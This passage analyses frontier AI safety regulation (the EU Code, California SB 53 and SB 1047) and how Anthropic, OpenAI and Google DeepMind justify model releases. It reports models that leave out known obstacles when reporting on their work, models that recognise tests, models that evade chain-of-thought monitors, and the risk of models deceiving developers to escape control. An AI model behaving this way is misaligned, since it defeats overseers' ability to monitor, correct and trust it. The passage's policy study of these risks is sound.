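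GovAI has nearly the opposite complaint, finding that developers still have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare. If one company reports how often its model answers virology questions correctly and another reports how much its model helps novices in a laboratory, the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous. A few more fixed rules, such as a common baseline and reporting format, would make both companies' arguments easier to check without settling in advance which risks are acceptable.

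## California's law and the developer's self-written framework

Under the EU Code, every signatory has to assess the same four risks and secure its models against the same reference attacker. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains hardly any rules of this kind. It requires each of the largest developers to write its own rules on a list of topics, and lets the state fine a company that breaks them. Because SB 53 is a statute, a company can't avoid it by declining to sign.

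### Which companies, and which risks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, is a *frontier developer*. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

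The act is about *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
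- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than the EU's list because it leaves out harmful manipulation and treats cyberattacks differently. If a criminal directs the hacking model from the earlier example through each step of a break-in, the criminal is supervising it, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not count either, unless they formed a single incident. The act also excludes falls in share prices, lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

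The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine how severe a harm must be before SB 53 applies. The act sets no numerical limit on how likely such a harm may be, so it has no acceptance criterion like the one for the compressed-air tank.

### Ten topics and a binding promise

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a *frontier AI framework*, meaning its own protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

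1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
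7. protecting unreleased models against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

An inspector could check most of this against a table of contents. The company decides what to write under each heading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in an analysis written days before the final vote, explained that the bill sets no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could address topic 5 by writing that it doesn't use third parties.

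SB 53 newly requires a company to follow the framework it wrote. Several developers had already published safety policies, but these were voluntary and some developers seemed to ignore them, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This also affects whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, describes a gap in whistleblower law. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create an obvious risk without breaking the law. SB 53 makes such a release illegal and protects employees who work on these risks when they report it to the attorney general.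 It doesn't protect contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in its last weeks.

### Reports to the public and to the state

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report* no later than the release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

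These are facts about what the company did and found. For the hacking model, the whole summary might read: "We gave the model 200 break-in exercises, and it solved 60. No outside evaluator took part. We added a filter." In an EU Model Report on the same model, the company would also have to explain why a score of 30% is acceptable.

SB 53 goes further than EU law on models that a company keeps for itself. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. Because the requirement covers only "any assessment", a company that has made none that quarter has nothing to send, although topic 10 should commit it to making some.

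The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most incidents on the act's list involve actual injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption should protect a company that announces, based on a careful trial, that its filter blocks 96% of attack requests, even if attackers later do better than the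 testers did. It should not protect the company if its own staff had already reported a trick that beats the filter half the time.

This ban is the closest SB 53 comes to an outside test of a developer's reasoning. A company that calls its model's risk "very low" must have reasonable grounds. But the act doesn't require that claim, so a cautious lawyer will probably advise the company to avoid the test by leaving it out.

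Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and their size depends on the severity of the violation. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the act gives private individuals no right to sue, and suggests that a $1 million penalty may be trivial for the companies concerned. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a misleading statement violates the act but faces no fine under it.

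### Where the act requires reasons

SB 53 never requires a developer to assert that a model's risk is acceptable or to justify releasing it. Topic 4 comes closest, because the framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before a release. But this only requires the company to describe a procedure. If the framework says that a committee examines the test results and votes, the company complies by holding the vote. It doesn't have to publish the committee's conclusion or reasons.

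The thresholds in Topic 2 mark when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and so when a developer should start to worry. They don't have to limit how much risk the developer may accept after adding safeguards, so Topic 2 doesn't demand an acceptance criterion, although it also looks as if it does.

In its published documents, a developer must give reasons for just two things. One is a material modification of its framework, which it has to publish with a justification within 30 days. The other is a redaction. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. (A confidential incident report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety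 incident.)

A developer whose first framework sets a threshold of 50% on the hacking exercises doesn't have to explain that figure, but the rule on modifications requires it to explain a later change, whether to 60% or to 20%. This gives a company that thinks it may want looser rules later a reason to start with them.

The act sets no standard for the justification either, so "Our competitors use 60%" would count as one. A developer could also explain only its most presentable change, although the attorney general could argue that each material change needs its own justification. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, proposes measuring this practice with a "silent revision rate", the share of material changes to a framework's commitments that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

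### A vague framework and a precise one

Alder and Birch are two imaginary companies, each with a model as good at hacking as the one in the earlier example. Their frameworks cover the same topics.

| Topic | Alder's framework | Birch's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We monitor our models for advanced hacking abilities." | A model is dangerous if it solves at least 20% of 200 break-in exercises without human help. |
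| Safeguards | "We apply safeguards suited to the risk." | A dangerous model needs a filter that blocks at least 90% of attack requests. Staff test the filter every 30 days. |
| Third parties | "We work with outside experts where useful." | An outside laboratory tests every dangerous model for 20 business days before release. |
| Release decision | "Senior managers consider the relevant evidence." | The chief risk officer signs a written report before release. |

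Both models solve 60 of the 200 exercises. Then a rival announces a launch, and both companies hurry. Each gives an outside laboratory 12 business days instead of the 20 the laboratory asked for, then releases its model. Each waits 45 days to retest its filter and finds that it now blocks only 87% of attack requests.

Birch has broken its framework three times. Its outside test was too short, it tested its filter too late, and the filter was too weak. The attorney general could seek up to $3 million. If Birch's transparency report also claimed that it had tested the model as the framework requires, that could be a fourth violation. Alder did the same things but has probably committed no violation. Its promise to use outside experts "where useful" allows a 12-day test, and would also have allowed it to skip the test.

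The difference grows with the number of promises. Suppose Birch's full framework contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, Alder's contains four, and staff have a 5% chance of breaking any given promise in a year. If the lapses are independent, Birch has an 87% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) and Alder has a 19% chance. Yet Birch's framework is far more useful to the public, because readers can learn from it what the company tests and how much danger it tolerates before acting.

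The act puts some limits on vagueness because it penalises a company for failing to publish a *compliant* document. The attorney general could argue that Alder's sentence about monitoring doesn't describe how Alder defines or assesses thresholds. This argument looks good against the first row of the table and weaker against the others.

Birch could also have avoided the problem by amending its framework before the launch to require ten days of outside testing. It would then have had up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't make clear whether a change can take effect before the company publishes it. If it can, Birch could stop following its published rules up to 30 days before the public sees the new ones.

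A company may still want a precise framework to reassure customers or give its engineers clear instructions, and if it has signed the EU Code, it needs measurable tiers anyway. But the full EU document goes to the AI Office in confidence, so a company could submit a precise framework like Birch's there and publish a looser one like Alder's in California. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Companies were already leaving these out before SB 53 took effect, and the act gives them a new reason to continue.

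### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, would have made Alder's framework unlawful. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It required their developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and barred them from releasing any model that did pose such a risk.

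SB 1047 also required a written safety protocol. Unlike SB 53, it required developers to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had been followed. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how its protocol compared in quality with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A vague protocol would therefore have increased a developer's legal risk, whereas under SB 53 it reduces that risk.

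SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general each year. The statement had to assess the harms the model could cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. Requiring the second assessment was close to asking for defeaters. Because compliance included not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, an officer who signed would in effect have asserted that the risk was reasonable. The bill came nearer to requiring a safety case than anything in SB 53, though it didn't call for a structured argument.

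| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework contains |
| Detail of the written rules | Enough for a third party to check compliance | No set level |
| Statement about remaining risk | Yearly, signed by a senior officer | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
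| Court order against the developer | Available to the attorney general | Not provided for |

Opponents doubted that anyone could know in advance what "unreasonable" meant. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post by a sceptic of AI regulation, describes SB 1047's rules on how companies develop models as "vague and impossible to comply with". Reasonable care is a familiar standard in negligence law, but courts usually apply it with the help of established practice, which frontier developers had little of in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, critics also thought that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

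Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons for rejecting the bill that September. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he asked a group of experts to develop an evidence-based approach.

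The result was the California Report of June 2025, whose motto is "trust but verify". The state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own technology and make sure others can check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues recommend, among other things, transparency about safety cases, because these show how developers "justify decisions around model safety". They call third-party risk assessment essential and warn that transparency is often insufficient without verification.

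The same report contains a possible explanation for why SB 53 doesn't require developers to justify a release. The US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than "highly subjective" statements. A company forced to publish its judgement of whether a 30% test score is acceptable would therefore have a better chance of overturning the law in court than one forced to publish only the score.

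SB 53 originally included more verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They added the good-faith exception and moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the California Report had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a company's characteristics.

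Three business groups still said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill ignored small companies with dangerous models, which had been Newsom's objection to SB 1047. He signed SB 53 anyway, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description fits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement but not its duty of reasonable care, which let developers choose their methods.

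### Trust, and how much verification

Two months after the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) welcomed the act as a first step but found it much too weak for the whole country. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

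A company does have to reduce a risk if it committed to that in its framework, so Birch would have to repair its filter. The group overlooks the required justification when it says that a company can drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", but this makes little practical difference because no one has to accept the justification.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the act in *Trust but Verify*, a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, so he is defending an approach he helped to design. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, but that waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own methods and disclose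 what they find, government bodies check the claims, and legislators can later write better rules.

This is a good case for publishing test results and reporting incidents, but a less convincing one for frameworks. A legislator who wants to set a limit on hacking ability in 2028 would need to know why one company chose 20% and another 50%, and SB 53 doesn't require either to explain. If the purpose is to learn from developers, their reasons would be some of the most useful evidence.

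The "verify" half also depends on state powers, which the act limits. The Office of Emergency Services can read the summaries it receives, and the attorney general can sue, but neither has a right under the act to inspect a company's models or repeat its tests. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Requiring more detail would help with companies like Alder, provided the state can enforce that requirement under the act's present wording.

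California is considering stronger checks. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, and emergency shutdowns, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that from 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance with its rules on frameworks. An auditor who only compared a developer's conduct with its promises would catch Birch's shortened test but find very little to check at Alder.

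### Answers to the seven questions

1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? The developer sets it, if anyone does. It must describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these needn't be numerical and needn't limit the risk that remains after safeguards.

2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? No. A transparency report can summarise the assessments and their results without drawing a conclusion from them.

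3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? No. The published documents have to contain reasons only for changes to the framework and for redactions.

4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? The developer chooses it. The act fixes the subjects of the summaries, but not the tests, the methods or the amount of detail.

5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? No. The framework must include any criteria that trigger an update to it, but these concern the company's general rules and not its decision about a particular model.

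6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? Not under the act. A large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, and "not at all" is a lawful answer unless its framework promises more.

7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? Only the developer. If its framework forbids the release and it goes ahead regardless, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million afterwards, while the model stays on the market.

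## What developers have published under these rules

Developers send full Model Reports to the AI Office, and these are not public. SB 53 does not require developers to give reasons for a release in the documents they publish under it. Outsiders therefore depend on what a company chooses to add, usually in a system card or a report under its own policy, to learn why it considers its model safe enough.

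Anthropic has published an argument made up of numbered claims. OpenAI publishes long lists of test results and compares some of them with the thresholds in its framework. Google DeepMind commits to writing safety cases for its most dangerous models, but an internal body decides whether to approve those cases.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15. Much of it concerns *misalignment*, when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic concludes that the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe is low, and supports this with eight claims, five of which deal with different kinds of misalignment.

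| Kind of misalignment | Risk before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

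Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none. That inference holds only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment had it existed.

Part of Claim 5 depends heavily on this. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try several times to do serious harm, that monitoring would cover many of the attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches 30% of attempts. Over ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But this calculation assumes that each attempt has a 30% chance of being caught, whatever happens on the others. A model that has learned to recognise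 the monitor could avoid it all ten times, just as damp could jam both the switch and the valve on the compressed-air tank.

Anthropic lists four limitations. The first is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These limitations are defeaters, though Anthropic doesn't call them that, and because the claims are numbered, a reader can work out which ones each defeater would weaken. The assessment also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review may help to find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't do much to support Claim 1, since a model with covert capabilities couldn't be relied on to reveal them.

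The "low" risk rating doesn't follow directly from the eight claims, however. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thinks its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The higher rating therefore works as a safety margin, but a reader who checked all eight claims still couldn't work out how large the margin is or why it stops at "low".

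Anthropic treats misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons as its core threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among them. He acknowledges that cyberattacks may be less likely to kill on a catastrophic scale, but cybersecurity tests produced the incidents that changed the misalignment rating.

Anthropic also disclosed a failure that its earlier risk assessment had missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, describes an eleven-month gap in coverage by the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The 133 million chats in The Next Web's headline went through without these filters. A developer can show that a filter stops 96% of attacks, argue correctly that 96% is enough, and still be wrong about the risk because the filter is off for some users.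 A rule requiring monthly checks that the filter is running everywhere would probably have exposed the gap sooner than a better safety argument.

### Fable 5.2 and the missing number

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The two products can share evidence about what the model can do, but they need different safety arguments. The argument for Fable relies on the filters, while the one for Mythos relies on vetting the users.

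Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model in two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, and graders assessed their reports.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
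| Highest feasibility score of any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |

The estimated labour saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, but nobody has produced a plan that graders consider feasible. Anthropic says this is because the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computation but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. This counts as an argument because it links the results to the conclusion by identifying where a would-be attacker would still get stuck.

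Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher feasibility score would have changed it. The model would be one point away from a limit of 4 but would have plenty of room under a limit of 8. Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell how large the safety margin is, and Anthropic could explain away each small increase. Mowshowitz suspects that this method won't give advance warning when a model is about to cross the threshold.

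Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research, where the company does have a rough threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress without AI help. He reports that a few days before the system card came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. If the two figures measure the same thing, the best estimate is just below the threshold, and an allowance for error of little more than 5% would push it over. The EU Code requires a developer to make such an allowance before it calls a risk acceptable.

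In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had already found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The sample alone is a serious problem, because even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%).

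The security blog's review reports that the models now score near the top of Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so these tests can no longer show how much better a new model is. Better tests would help, but the company is likely to depend more on judgement just as its models approach the threshold, and it will matter more whether the company can defend that judgement in writing.

### GPT-6.2 and the list of results

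OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability.

| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this level means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and more monitoring. Before the launch,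 it also announced that at first only a group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

These are clear statements about capability, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that its model crossed a threshold the company had set itself. The safety claim is much vaguer. OpenAI writes that it has applied "our strongest safeguards yet" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This compares GPT-6.2 with earlier models, but the strongest safeguards so far could still be too weak for a more dangerous model. OpenAI made similar comparisons for GPT-6 Astra, which it called "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

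OpenAI makes a more ambitious commitment in its *Preparedness Framework*, to "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient", which would require an argument. It writes something like that argument for internal use in a *Safeguards Report*, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, lists every identified path to severe harm, the measures against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. A group of internal advisers then judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If OpenAI published this report with the sensitive details removed, outsiders would have most of a safety case.

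OpenAI arranges its system cards differently, mainly by test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), results on jailbreaks, health questions, honesty and similar matters fill the first 70 pages, and the assessment against the framework starts on page 71. The GPT-6.2 card puts this assessment near the front and has sections on how harm could come about, but most of its headings still name tests and safeguards.

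The arrangement matters because some of OpenAI's results undermine others. Mowshowitz lists several weaknesses that OpenAI reports:

- Both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.
- Both became easier to jailbreak during development, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse.
- GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising that it is being tested.
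- In some tests, it is better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before answering.

The third weakness casts doubt on every reassuring test score, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The fourth weakens the monitoring that is supposed to catch bad behaviour after release. A safety case would list both as defeaters, next to the claims they threaten, and would have to explain why those claims still hold. In a list of results, the reader has to work out what the weaknesses affect. Mowshowitz works this out himself and concludes that monitoring the chain of thought has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, although monitors with access to the model's actions as well can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

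Outside testing of the same model did lead to a change before launch. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards. The model is meant to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's separate filters are meant to catch those it doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how, with the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. With all safeguards on, every version refused throughout.

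A test of the complete product would have missed the problem, since the filters were hiding it. To see why the second layer matters, suppose a filter misses 4% of dangerous requests. If the model refuses 90% of those that get past the filter, only 0.4% succeed, but if it refuses almost none, nearly 4% do. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the two layers fail independently.)

SecureBio had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. That is 15 weekdays, compared with the EU Code's example of 20, and it had the updated versions for only the last six. It delivered preliminary findings within the first five days, so a short test can be useful, but nobody knows what it would have found with another week.

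### Google DeepMind's unpublished safety cases

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind makes the most explicit use of safety cases. Its framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, when a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind prepares safeguards, then writes a safety case arguing that they reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body has to approve the safety case before general release. The Future of Life Institute says Google DeepMind may update a safety case if monitoring after release shows that an update is needed.

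This closely follows the British model, except that the author and the judge work for the same company. The requirement also applies only at the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's leading model when the institute examined it in 2025, had reached none of the critical levels for weapons, hacking or AI research. It had crossed an *alert threshold* for hacking, a lower limit that serves as a safety margin. In response, the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

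Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has since reached version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, highlights two changes. First, the company added *tracked capability levels*, at which it starts assessing and reducing a risk before the risk becomes critical. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities behind Anthropic's Claim 1. Second, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded non-state groups, which are much like the reference attacker in the EU Code.

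Google DeepMind publishes its evidence in separate reports on individual models. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes how it estimated the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff looked for situations where the model could give attackers significant help, drawing on published research, past cases, surveys of experts and their own judgement. They call the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" because data is so scarce, and use them mainly to decide which situations to study first.

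That is a sensible way to use unreliable estimates. It also shows why such a company might avoid a numerical limit on risk. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a model with an estimated one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster might have a one-in-10,000 chance, so a limit of one in 100,000 wouldn't settle whether to release it.

### Comparisons between companies

The Future of Life Institute checked eight developers against the EU Code's measures on safeguards and thresholds. It read their public frameworks and the system cards of their latest models, as they stood in 2025, and described its findings without scoring the developers on these measures.

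| Developer | Safeguards in the framework | From results to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly defined attackers for security; general aims for deployment, without measurable protocols | The chief executive and a responsible officer decide |
| OpenAI | Examples only, with ways to check that they work | Internal advisers review reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels, but few specific measures | Review of a safety case before deployment |
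| Meta | Examples only, chosen to suit the model | Tests against the company's own threat scenarios |
| xAI | Training and filters, not tied to its threshold | Public benchmarks and monitoring of live use |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found | No public framework found |

The row for xAI shows that the company had a threshold and safeguards, but its framework didn't connect them, so a reader couldn't tell what xAI would do if a model crossed the threshold. An inspector with a checklist could easily miss this gap because both items were present. The three Chinese developers may have had internal rules, but they had published none that outsiders could hold them to.

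The comparison is a useful record of what companies had promised before SB 53 took effect, though parts of it are out of date. Google DeepMind has a newer framework, and Anthropic has changed its policy, including its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

A more recent study, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how open the companies are and how far outsiders can verify what they report, but did not test the models. Both studies therefore measure the quality of documents, and their results do not establish how dangerous a model is or whether a company complied with the law.

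### One framework for two sets of rules

A company that has signed the EU Code and falls under SB 53 needs a framework for each. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that one document can probably serve both. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and lets anyone reuse the text. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU Code. In November METR added material from SB 53 and a key showing which passages come from which source.

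Most of the structure comes from the Code, with its four compulsory risks, tiers, safety margins and Model Reports. The November version adds a section on the reports about internal use that California requires. The Code and SB 53 overlap substantially because SB 53 mostly lists topics that a framework must address, and a company that follows the Code has already covered many of them.

METR's sample tier for hacking is more precise than most of what companies publish. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR reasons that such a model could cheaply automate attacks that now need teams of skilled people, making them far more frequent. A company must protect the model against theft by most attackers before developing it and, before release, must check the identity of customers who want its advanced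 hacking abilities.

In other places, METR leaves the developer to supply the reasoning. The template lists the points in training at which the developer will run tests, such as every doubling of effective computing power, followed by a bracketed note for the company to add its justification. Only the developer can explain why the steps in the template are enough for its own models. METR warns that the sample safeguards may not be sufficient and that the document may not fully comply with either set of rules. It also says it doesn't believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

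Using one document would also disadvantage the company, because its precise, confidential promises to the AI Office would become public, and enforceable in California.

### An alleged breach and a shelved model

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

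The two sides disagreed about how to read a sentence in OpenAI's framework, and the correct reading did not depend on whether the model was dangerous. The reading matters under SB 53 because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Under the EU Code, OpenAI would also have had to explain why the risk was acceptable without the extra safeguards, however it had worded its framework.

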